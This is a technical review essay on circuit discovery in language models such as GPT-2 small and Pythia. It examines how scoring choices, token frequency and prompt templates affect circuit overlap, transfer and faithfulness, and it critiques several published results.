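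Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence and counted the prompt as a success only if the first word was the indirect object's name. But "John gave the keys to" has natural continuations without a name, such as "the car" or "the house". If the model wrote "the", the test recorded a failure even if the model assigned Mary a higher probability than John. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report what the model wrote instead of the right name, so readers can't tell how many failures were of this kind.

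This would also explain why "the keys" stands out from "the ball", "the gift", "the bag" and "the flowers", which have the same article. Keys are often keys *to* something, unlike the other objects. This explanation is untested, but it would be easy to check because the researchers released the model's individual answers. A more direct test would compare the logits of the two names on the same prompts. If "Mary" still scored well above "John", the circuit would be working normally and the effect would come from the phrase "the keys to". If "John" scored higher, the object would be interfering with the choice between the names, which would be much more surprising.

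Two of the paper's statements about earlier work are wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that their eight objects come from the original item lists. But in the templates of Wang and colleagues, every object is a single token and follows "a" when it first appears, so "the keys" and "the flowers" would not fit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also describe their overall accuracy of 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues reported no such range, and neither of their two figures, 99.3% and 49%, measures how often the first word was right.

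The audit therefore shows that a harmless-looking object can dominate an error analysis, but not that the original prompt set contained a filler that makes the model fail. Such an object could also affect circuit research, because some researchers trace circuits only on prompts that the model completes correctly. If they judged correctness by the first word, nearly all the prompts with "the keys" would be excluded from their data.

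### Where the circuit does worst

Failures of the model are different from failures of the circuit. The circuit's output differs most from the model's on prompts with romantic objects such as a kiss. The circuit may still have predicted the right name on these prompts, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the probabilities of all possible next words. After "gave a kiss to", the full model might give some probability to other continuations that the isolated circuit misses.

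Gender may matter most when the object is romantic. GPT-2 small could have learned from its training text that a kiss is more likely between some pairs of people than others, in which case the effect of the object would depend on the names. Nobody seems to have tested gender and object together. A researcher could do this in the experiment with four groups by running every pair of names once with "a kiss" and once with "a drink".

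Hard pairs of names should be tested the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit reproduces few of the model's wrong answers, and the enumeration of all BABA prompts shows that some of the model's errors cluster around pairs such as Lisa and Katie. Running the isolated circuit on these pairs would show whether it also does poorly on them. If the circuit confidently chose "Katie", its average faithfulness would barely fall, since such pairs are rare, but it would be missing whatever makes them hard for the model.

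### Why accuracy ranges from 57% to 99%

Published figures for how well GPT-2 small does this task differ so much that they seem contradictory, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | Prompts | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 templates, both name orders | right name scores above the subject | 99.3% |
| *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* | all BABA prompts | right name scores above the subject | 98.7% |
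| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 4 templates, 8 objects including "the keys" | first word is the right name | 79.7% |
| Xu, for "GPT-2 124M" | 1 template, both name orders | right name scores above the subject | 57% |
| Xu, for "GPT-2 124M" | 1 template, both name orders | right name scores above every other token | 13% |

The first two figures agree well. The third comes from a stricter test, in which the right name has to score higher than every other word, not only the subject's name. That figure also depends heavily on one object, "the keys", without which it would be 92.5%.

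The two ways of scoring can give very different results for the same model on the same prompts. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models larger than GPT-2 small. One of them, OLMoE, gave the right name a higher probability than the subject in 99.6% of prompts, but the right name was the top prediction in only 58.6%. In about 41% of prompts, the most probable next token was a function word or a punctuation mark rather than a name.

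Scoring can't explain the 57%, because that figure and the 99.3% are both based on the same comparison of two names. The wording of the prompts can't explain it either, because Xu used "When … and … went to the …", which differs from one of the original templates only in its first word. The most likely explanation is that Xu used a different model. In the first paper of the same series, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small but trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, with a public program called nanoGPT. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues studied, was trained on different data and therefore has different weights.

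Two models with the same architecture can differ this much. Early in its training, the similar-sized Pythia model that Dahiya and Blondin studied chose the right name in only 32% of prompts. The later paper does not say where its "GPT-2 124M" came from, so the identification is uncertain. If it is correct, Xu's statement that "GPT-2 small does not solve IOI" is wrong about the model in which Wang and colleagues found their circuit, and the 57% should not be cited as a result for that model.

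## Does the circuit depend on how common the tokens are?

The main test of this question used a copying task. Circuits found on more common and less common words often had quite different edges, yet each worked almost as well on the other's words. No published study seems to have repeated the test with common and rare names in the indirect object task, where frequency could matter in ways the copying task can't show.

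### Why frequency could matter

Templates usually need fillers that are one token long, which favors common words. A tokenizer tends to give a frequent word its own token and split a rarer one into several. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which compares sentences made from common and rare words, reports that the rare versions had more tokens despite similar word counts. The objects in the original indirect object templates, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reprints, are all everyday words: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack.

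A longer list of fillers doesn't remove this limit. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, all single tokens. On the half reserved for testing, GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in about 99% of prompts, with an average logit difference of about 3.3. Both figures are close to the original results. The model's success therefore doesn't depend on the original 100 names, but it might still depend on the names being fairly common.

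A circuit may depend on how common the prompt's tokens are, because models process rare and common tokens differently. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that the representations of frequent tokens changed more from layer to layer than those of rare tokens, in both a language model and a translation model. Earlier work by the same researchers found an attention head in translation models that mostly attended to the rarest tokens in a sentence. Such a head could matter a great deal in a sentence with an unusual name but seem unimportant in a prompt set without one.

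The one-token rule can also affect a circuit for reasons other than frequency. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. When Llama-2-7b translated French words into English, ablating the meaning-copying heads did less damage if the French words were single tokens, perhaps because the token-copying heads could then perform the task too. A researcher who used only one-token words would underestimate how much the model relies on the meaning-copying heads.

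### Copying more and less common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the frequency of the words while keeping the task the same. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the first five again. The model had to supply the target, the kind of copying that induction heads do. A shortened prompt might be "lamp river cloth stone paper window lamp river cloth", where the right continuation is "stone".

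The researchers counted how often each token appears in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and grouped the tokens into four frequency bands, with midpoints of about 2.4, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million tokens. All the words in a prompt came from the same band. A fifth set, the control, used words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

Rare words also tend to be longer and are more often capitalized. To control for these differences, Makou and colleagues used only lowercase whole words and gave each band the same distribution of word lengths, which left 703 words per band. A still rarer band had only 97 suitable words. The researchers analyzed it separately, without matching for length, and found much the same pattern.

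They searched for circuits with ACDC in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They made the reference prompts by replacing the second run of five words with random words from the same band, which removed the repetition. They ran the search three times for each model and each of the five sets of words, sampling new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band, so rarer words didn't make the task much harder for them. The smallest model got only 30% right in the lowest band and 67% in the highest, which makes its circuits harder to interpret.

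### Different edges, similar performance

Judged by edges alone, the circuits appear to differ with word frequency. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average edge overlap of only 0.366. Circuits for less common words were also larger in the four bigger models, though the differences in size were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the 410-million-parameter model, for example, circuits averaged 3,976 edges in the lowest band and 3,296 in the highest.

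The overlap is less striking next to the overlap between circuits from the same band.

| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own set of words | Circuit's accuracy on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
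| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Two searches in the largest model produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.385, even when both used the same token-frequency band. Changing the band lowered the overlap by 0.019. Frequency has a statistically detectable effect on which edges are chosen in all five models, but most of the variation comes from repeating the search on new prompts.

The last two columns show that the circuits transfer well. Makou and colleagues call this combination of different structure and similar performance *phantom specialization*.

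One explanation is that the model has several routes for the same information. Suppose the copying works if either edge P or edge Q is present. ACDC removes an edge if the output barely changes without it, so it can remove whichever of the two it tests first and must then keep the other. A slight difference between the two sets of prompts may determine which edge ACDC keeps. The resulting circuits then have different edges, even though the model did the same thing on both sets.

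This would also explain the results of combining the five circuits. In the largest model, the edges found in all five recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges found in at least three recovered about all of it (at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters). If each circuit keeps either P or Q, the edges common to all five may include neither, but one of the two must appear in at least three.

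Makou and colleagues also report that, starting from the edges common to all bands, adding those specific to one band helped on other bands 81 to 97% as much as on that band. This seems to be the same result as in the table. In every model, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the difference in performance between the full circuit and the common edges alone, so the added edges were apparently all the circuit's remaining edges, not only those unique to its band.

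In the largest model, circuits lost accuracy when transferred from common words to rarer ones but not in the other direction, a difference hidden by the averages in the table. Circuits from the two higher-frequency bands achieved only 71.7% accuracy on words from the two lower bands, compared with an average of about 83% for circuits found on those words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the larger circuits for rarer words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That explanation doesn't require a separate mechanism for rare words, but a circuit found using templates filled only with common words could still be missing edges that help with rarer ones.

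### Exchanging internal states

Makou and colleagues also tested the full models instead of the circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the run on a second prompt with a different target word. If a model handled the two bands in incompatible ways, it should have failed to produce the first prompt's target when the prompts came from different bands. The four larger models produced that target 96 to 99% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

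These percentages come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. After the last layer, the output depends only on the residual stream at that position, so copying the stream copies the answer, however the model computed it. In the two largest models, two more layers followed the exchange, so the result is somewhat more informative, but it still mainly shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for both bands. The transfer of circuits is better evidence about the computation before the exchange.

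The models did reach their answers later for rarer words. The researchers converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if the model ended there. These intermediate predictions settled on the final one 61 to 72% of the way through the layers for common words, compared with 78 to 90% for rarer words. The cause is unclear, and differences in which components the models used don't explain it.

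### Keeping a component or keeping its connections

A circuit can seem far more complete if researchers test its components instead of its edges. Suppose an attention head has 200 outgoing edges and the search selects three. An *edge-level* test keeps those three and ablates the other 197. A *component-level* test, which Makou and colleagues call source-level, keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit.

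The difference was greatest for the edges common to all five circuits. In the largest model, this core was 12.4% accurate in the edge-level test and 97.4% accurate in the component-level test, almost the same as the full model. The gap was 85 percentage points in that model and 22 in the smallest. The extra accuracy came from connections that the search had not selected, so a component-level test would make the core look like a complete circuit even though its own edges can hardly do the task.

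The 85 points apply to this deliberately reduced core, so they don't represent the typical error in published faithfulness scores. A component-level test is also reasonable if the claim is only that certain components are enough. Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads in roughly this way, and their score supports a claim about those heads but can't show that the connections drawn between them are the ones that matter.

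### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

To check whether their methods would detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. The other was to answer from a memorized table and ignore the rest of the prompt.

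In six of the seven models that learned both rules, the copying rule depended on attention heads and the memorized rule on MLPs. The researchers confirmed this by ablating each group before they looked for circuits. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an edge overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the methods can distinguish two clearly separate mechanisms, but a difference between common and rare words would probably be much subtler.

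Circuits did slightly better on the words in their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and this advantage was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers argue that it comes from the type of ablation, because it nearly disappeared when they replaced activations with zero. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models' circuits to less than 1% accuracy, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. When they used averages instead, the advantage was no longer significant, but the estimates for those three models were larger, at about 5 to 7 points. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a modest amount of real specialization. The researchers estimate that the smallest advantage the main test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

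The tests also can't detect what a component contributes to all rare words alike. The reference prompts use words from the same frequency band as the original prompts, so ablating the component leaves that contribution in place.

The search also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so it could not show whether a model used an edge at different positions for common and rare words. The researchers compared how the estimated importance of shared edges was spread over the last five positions and found only slight differences between bands. They did not search for separate circuits at each position or examine the features inside each component, so they could have missed further differences there.

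Finally, none of the words were truly rare, since even a word at the bottom of the lowest band appears almost 400,000 times in the Pile. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) includes words that appeared only once in a model's training data, and one model that treats whole words as tokens dropped to chance on a test of their meaning. Words that rare seldom have their own token, so a design based on single tokens can't include them.

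### Subject–verb agreement

Makou and colleagues repeated part of the study on a grammatical task. In a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model has to prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Both nouns came from the same frequency band, and the main comparison used three bands with matched word lengths.

The circuits again transferred well. Their advantage on their own frequency band was only 0.2 to 1.9 points, and it was significant in only one model. The edges found in at least three of the five circuits again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. The copying results therefore don't establish a general rule that rare words need larger circuits.

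Rare words don't necessarily make this kind of task harder either. In *FreqBLiMP*'s agreement tests, a misleading noun in a relative clause reduced accuracy by a median of 24.3 percentage points with common words but 17.1 with the rarest. Common words may have associations that interfere with the grammar. This result concerns the models' answers, not their circuits, but it suggests that using common words in a prompt set could add a difficulty that has little to do with the task.

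### When edge overlap is not enough

The copying study weakens any claim that a model uses two mechanisms when the only evidence is that two circuits have different edges. The edges should at least differ more than they do between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, and each circuit should do worse on the other's prompts. Even then, a gap in performance may only mean that one circuit is more complete.

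The evidence that GPT-2 small processes ABBA and BABA prompts differently is stronger because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice between interchangeable edges. It comes from replacing the word "and" and from the signals that a single name mover receives.

### Names in the indirect object task

Existing results give only indirect hints about the effect of name frequency. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 29 common first names and broke down the model's failures by object and template, but their main breakdown does not include name frequency. GPT-2 small has difficulty with the pair Lisa and Katie, but the frequency of these names is only one of several possible reasons.

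The copying study gives some reason to expect that a circuit found with common names would also work with less common ones, since copying and indirect object identification both involve detecting a repetition and copying a word. But except in the control, each copying prompt used words of similar frequency. An indirect object prompt can pair a common name with a rare one, and the model may assign a higher probability to the common name regardless of its role. As with a bias toward men's names, random sampling would hide this effect by averaging it out.

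The four-group experiment proposed for gender would also work here, with common and rare names replacing men's and women's names and the genders balanced within each group. Researchers should search for a circuit several times in each group and test every circuit on the other groups. Names such as Mark, Grace and Rose would need care because they are also ordinary words, which inflates their counts.

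Pythia would be a practical model for this experiment because its training text is public, whereas OpenAI never released the text used to train GPT-2. Testing truly rare names would also require names several tokens long, which the labeled spans of Haklay and colleagues could handle.

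## Does a circuit found with one template explain another?

A circuit found with one template often explains another, but in many cases only in one direction. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt sets, each pair containing two versions of the same task. In 43 pairs, each set's circuit did about as well on the other set as that set's own circuit. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

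As with word frequency, the baseline is how much circuits vary between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt.

### Variation without a new template

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation by running EAP-IG many times on slightly different data. They made 100 prompt sets by drawing at random from the original with replacement (a *bootstrap*), so each set repeated some prompts and lacked others. They also generated fresh prompts from the same source and, separately, paraphrased prompts. The tasks were IOI, year completion ("greater-than") and subject–verb agreement. The table shows the average edge overlap between circuits.

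| Models and tasks | Bootstrap | Fresh prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all results | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| The same, without subject–verb agreement | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than drawing new prompts did.

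The low bootstrap figures are odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh prompts, so the first two columns should be similar. The original data may have differed from the generated data in size or content. One sign of this is that the IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% in the test with fresh prompts. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but these results support that conclusion only weakly.

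The bootstrap circuits for GPT-2 small sometimes fell into separate groups instead of varying around one typical circuit. So even a clear split between two kinds of circuit may not come from a difference between templates.

The circuit found also depends on the reference prompts with which the original prompts are contrasted. In another test, Méloux and colleagues replaced the reference prompts with noisy versions of the originals, adding random numbers to the model's representation of each token at noise strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the edge overlap was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2, and the search selected different components as the noise grew.

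### A steadier way to score edges

Some of this variation is estimation error, which a better method can reduce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose one called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. EAP-IG averages the gradients from all the steps and multiplies the result by the total change in the edge's activation, as if the activation had changed equally in every step. CEAP uses the same gradients but multiplies each one by the activation's change in that step, then adds up the products.

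Suppose an edge's activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0.1, and by 1 in the second, where it is 0.9. EAP-IG scores the edge at 10 × 0.5 = 5. CEAP scores it at 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is the edge's real effect if the gradient stays constant within each step. Wu and colleagues prove that when the effects of several model branches simply add up, CEAP ranks the branches in the order of their patching effects, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

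Researchers tested CEAP on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models and the same three tasks. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four non-overlapping sets of 1,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. CEAP's edge overlap matched or exceeded EAP-IG's, and its circuits were about as faithful. CEAP removes some of the noise in the scores, but it can't remove real differences between prompts, which are considerable even when researchers measure every patching effect exactly.

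### Two groups of templates with almost no edges in common

For each task, Wu and colleagues then took 1,000 prompts written in different templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They chose the circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of a perfect score.

The clearest result came from GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the templates split into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

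This difference is much larger than the one between paraphrases in the earlier study. Wu and colleagues cite that study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but its February 2026 version reports an average overlap of 0.80, which is hardly a dramatic change. The two results may still be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole prompt sets before selecting a circuit, and averaging can hide differences between single prompts.

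The agreement task also shows that a circuit can be stable on one kind of prompt but not on a more varied set. In Méloux and colleagues' tests, the agreement circuit for GPT-2 small was the most stable. With the usual settings it was a single edge, and every search found the same one (an overlap of 1.00). But their prompts were very uniform. With more varied templates, the same task in the same model produced two groups of circuits that hardly overlapped.

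Wu and colleagues considered *sparse training*, which forces most of a model's weights to be zero, as a possible remedy. Earlier work had found that sparse models use smaller circuits, possibly because each model merges its circuits for different templates into one. The team tested this possibility on sparse models trained on computer code, with one task about single and double quotation marks and another about "else" and "elif".

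The models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose substantially as the number of nonzero weights fell, but the overlap between the two tasks also rose, to about the level found between templates of the quotation-mark task. A model with few nonzero weights may have to use the same components for many purposes, which would raise every overlap even if the circuits for different templates weren't merging. Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence of real merging, but they don't claim to have ruled out some.

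Almost all of this evidence concerns which edges the search selected. Only one example tests whether a circuit from one group of templates works on the other. Patching one prompt with a circuit found on another should have made plural verbs more likely, but the model favored singular verbs. This shows that a circuit can have the opposite effect on a different prompt, but one example can't establish how often that happens.

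### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

Rai and colleagues tested transfer systematically with 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of IOI, 17 of *entity binding*, 5 of addition and 3 of completing a repeated sequence. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and their boxes, as in "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C", and the model must name the object in a given box. The variants differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (the order of the names, for example) or subject matter (letters in place of names). They compared only variants that were meant to differ in one respect.

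The circuit for each variant was the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score on 600 prompts, and it was tested on 200 other prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Faithfulness scores from different prompt sets are hard to compare because the formula divides by the original prompt's effect on the full model, and a small effect can greatly inflate the result. If the full model's score rises by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, even though the two increases differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues report that, on the agreement task, a circuit of 31 edges missed a perfect score by 0.27, while some larger circuits for the same prompt missed it by about 80.

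Rai and colleagues therefore compared two circuits on the same prompts. To test whether variant A's circuit transfers to variant B, they subtracted the faithfulness of A's circuit on B's prompts from the faithfulness of B's own circuit on those prompts. They counted the transfer as a failure only if this shortfall was larger than a *noise floor*, based on how much a circuit's score varied when they resampled the test prompts. The typical floor was 0.056.

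| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are better evidence about lists of boxes than about templates in general. Sequence completion circuits transferred every time, which is good evidence that a change of prompt doesn't always require a new circuit. When each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded.

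The most striking failure involves lists of eight objects. When Qwen had to name the object in the eighth box, the circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of only 0.27. Rai and colleagues write that this circuit scored 0.93 on its own prompts, but their full results give 0.80, and 0.93 is the score of the eighth-box circuit on eighth-box questions. The first-box circuit therefore lost 0.53 when tested on eighth-box questions, and scored 0.66 lower than the eighth-box circuit did on them.

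In the opposite direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, where the first-box circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues counted this as a successful transfer because the score didn't fall short. But a score of 1 would match the full model, and 1.22 is about as far from 1 as 0.80 is. The circuit found on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, which means its preference for the right answer rose almost twice as much as the full model's. That also counts as a success, although the circuit matches the full model poorly.

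The failures vary just as much in size. On addition, the largest shortfall for any pair was about 0.03, so the two one-way pairs there differ very little from the pairs that transferred both ways. They still count the same in the table as the shortfall of 0.66.

### What a one-way transfer could mean

Rai and colleagues suggest that the 86 one-way pairs arise either because the mechanism for one variant includes the mechanism for the other, or because the two mechanisms partly overlap. But the search may also have missed edges that the model uses for one of the variants.

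Some results for GPT-2 small suggest that the circuit search worked poorly on certain prompts. The circuit that EAP-IG found on BABA prompts had a faithfulness of 0.89 on prompts with an extra sentence about the indirect object, while the circuit found on those longer prompts scored only 0.56. The BABA circuit should not explain the longer prompts better than their own circuit does, unless the search on them went badly.

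Rai and colleagues also searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with a slower method that ablates each edge directly instead of estimating its effect. These circuits were more faithful on the prompts used to find them, so the differences between them are easier to interpret.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA | Faithfulness on both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
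| ABBA prompts | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| BABA prompts | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Both orders pooled | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The BABA circuit works on both name orders. The ABBA circuit recovers only about half of the model's performance on BABA prompts, so it seems to lack something needed for those prompts. The faster method gave the same result. This asymmetry fits earlier evidence that GPT-2 small has features for BABA prompts that have little effect on ABBA prompts.

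In the last row, a researcher who mixed the two orders and tested the circuit on the same mixture would report an excellent faithfulness of 0.94 and might never learn that it was 0.57 on ABBA prompts. In all three rows the pooled score is almost identical to the BABA score, perhaps because most of the pooled prompts were BABA prompts, or because the BABA prompts had a much larger effect on the model and so dominated the average. Including both orders in a prompt set is not enough to make them count equally.

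It is still surprising that the circuit found on BABA prompts alone did better on ABBA prompts than the pooled circuit. Repeating each search on new prompts would show whether this was luck.

The BABA circuit also scored 0.97 on a "passive" variant, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by". This variant reverses the roles of giver and recipient, because Mary now gives the drink, although Rai and colleagues describe the roles as unchanged. So the circuit for "identifying the indirect object" works just as well when the answer is not an indirect object. The result makes sense if the circuit mostly avoids the repeated name, which is John in both versions.

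### The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers

Rai and colleagues consider these seven pairs their strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. Three are entity-binding pairs, each comparing the eighth box with an earlier one, and the other four are IOI pairs.

In three of the IOI pairs, one for each model, letters replaced the names, as in "Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person". In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with names scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, while the circuit found with letters scored 0.83. On prompts with ordinary names, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. This failure to transfer is consistent across models and too large to be an accident of the test prompts.

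The cause is less clear. This variant replaces the names with letters, but it also adds the word "Person" before each letter. This makes "Person" a second repeated word in the prompt and the last word before the answer, where the ordinary prompts have "to". Since the name movers work at the last token and other heads respond to repeated tokens, either change could alter the circuit even if the model treats X and Y much like names. A prompt about "X and Y", without "Person", would be a cleaner comparison.

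The remaining IOI pair compares prompts that have three people with prompts that mention the indirect object twice. In Llama, one of the two shortfalls was 0.064, not far above the noise floor of 0.047. One of the entity-binding pairs has a shortfall even closer to the noise floor (0.059 against about 0.053).

These close calls matter because the noise floor measures only the variation from resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. Rai and colleagues did not repeat the search on new prompts of the same variant to see how much the new circuit's score would differ, and the bootstrap results suggest that it could differ a good deal. The largest failures would almost certainly still count as failures under a stricter test, but a few of the seven pairs might not.

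### Overlap is a poor guide to transfer

In the same experiments, circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an edge overlap of 0.58, which is a sensible baseline. Two random sets of edges of that size would have an overlap of 0.026.

| Outcome | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 0.45 |

Pairs that transferred in both directions had no more edges in common than pairs that transferred in one. The seven pairs that failed completely had less overlap, but still far more than expected by chance.

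Individual cases are even less predictable. In Llama, the circuits for sums such as "10 + 50 =" and for questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an overlap of 0.35, yet each was nearly as faithful on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts. In Qwen, the circuits for the third and eighth boxes had a higher overlap, 0.46, but the third-box circuit's faithfulness fell short by 0.54 on eighth-box questions.

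Overlap was more informative when Rai and colleagues varied one thing gradually. In Qwen, circuits for neighboring boxes overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76. Overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth boxes, and transfer weakened in the same way.

### One circuit made from two tasks

Even a circuit that transfers perfectly may contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks and searching for a single circuit.

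| Model | Circuit found on | Faithfulness on the first task | Faithfulness on the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 small | sequence completion | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 small | both, mixed | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Llama | addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Llama | entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Llama | both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first task is IOI for GPT-2 small and addition for Llama. The separate circuits were almost useless on each other's task. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit did worse on IOI than a model with everything ablated. The mixed circuits did at least as well on each task as the separate circuit for that task.

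Of the edges in Llama's mixed circuit, 28% were in both the addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. So the search combined parts of two circuits rather than discovering a general mechanism that solves both tasks.

A faithfulness test can't detect whether a circuit mixes separate mechanisms for different prompts, because it keeps the whole circuit switched on for every prompt. On an addition prompt, the addition edges produce the answer and the entity-binding edges don't interfere. The reverse happens on an entity-binding prompt. A high score shows that the circuit contains enough to handle the prompts, but not that it handles them all in the same way. Researchers could look for a mixture by ablating parts of the circuit and checking whether some matter only for certain prompts.

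The mixed circuit and the addition circuit are the same size, but only 43% of the mixed circuit's edges come from the addition circuit, and the two have an overlap of about 0.27. The search therefore dropped more than half of the addition circuit's edges with no loss of faithfulness on addition.

The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2 small, when IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. At 40%, the two were equally faithful. So if a third of the templates in a prompt set trigger a different mechanism, the resulting circuit could contain both mechanisms, and the faithfulness score wouldn't show it.

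Mixing didn't always have this effect. When Rai and colleagues applied the cruder EAP method to a mix of addition and entity binding in Llama, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition. They conclude only that a search can merge two mechanisms without the merger showing up in the faithfulness score.

### Averaging over paraphrases

The mixing result also affects a solution proposed in *Beyond Patching*, a method meant to find circuits "tied to the task rather than the prompt". For each of 100 examples of a task, the researchers write five paraphrases. They compute how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its performance on each paraphrase, and average the results over the five. Effects of wording should cancel out in the average, while effects of the task remain. The researchers then look for patterns that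 recur across the 100 examples and rank the heads and MLPs by how much they contribute to those patterns. This search needs no reference prompts.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as EAP-IG's or better. For IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads under each method all belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand.

Wording considerably affected the raw measurements, so averaging has plenty of variation to remove. For IOI, the results for two paraphrases of the same example differed, on average, 57% as much as the averaged results for two different examples. The figure was 13% for one version of subject–verb agreement and 81% for a task about colored objects.

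But the main experiments measure how much of the model's behavior depends on the top-ranked components. They don't compare rankings from two separate sets of paraphrases, which would be the natural test of consistency. Averaging also can't distinguish random effects of wording from different mechanisms. If a model used one circuit for active sentences and another for passive ones, averaging over both could give a stable ranking that included components from both circuits.

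### One circuit or many?

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from results like these, and Wu and colleagues' is the most pessimistic. They argue that a task can be written in endlessly many templates and that different templates trigger different circuits, so finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible. If so, nobody can be sure how changing a known circuit will affect the model on an untested template. They also see the separate circuits as a sign of limited intelligence, because they think a more capable model would compress them into one general procedure.

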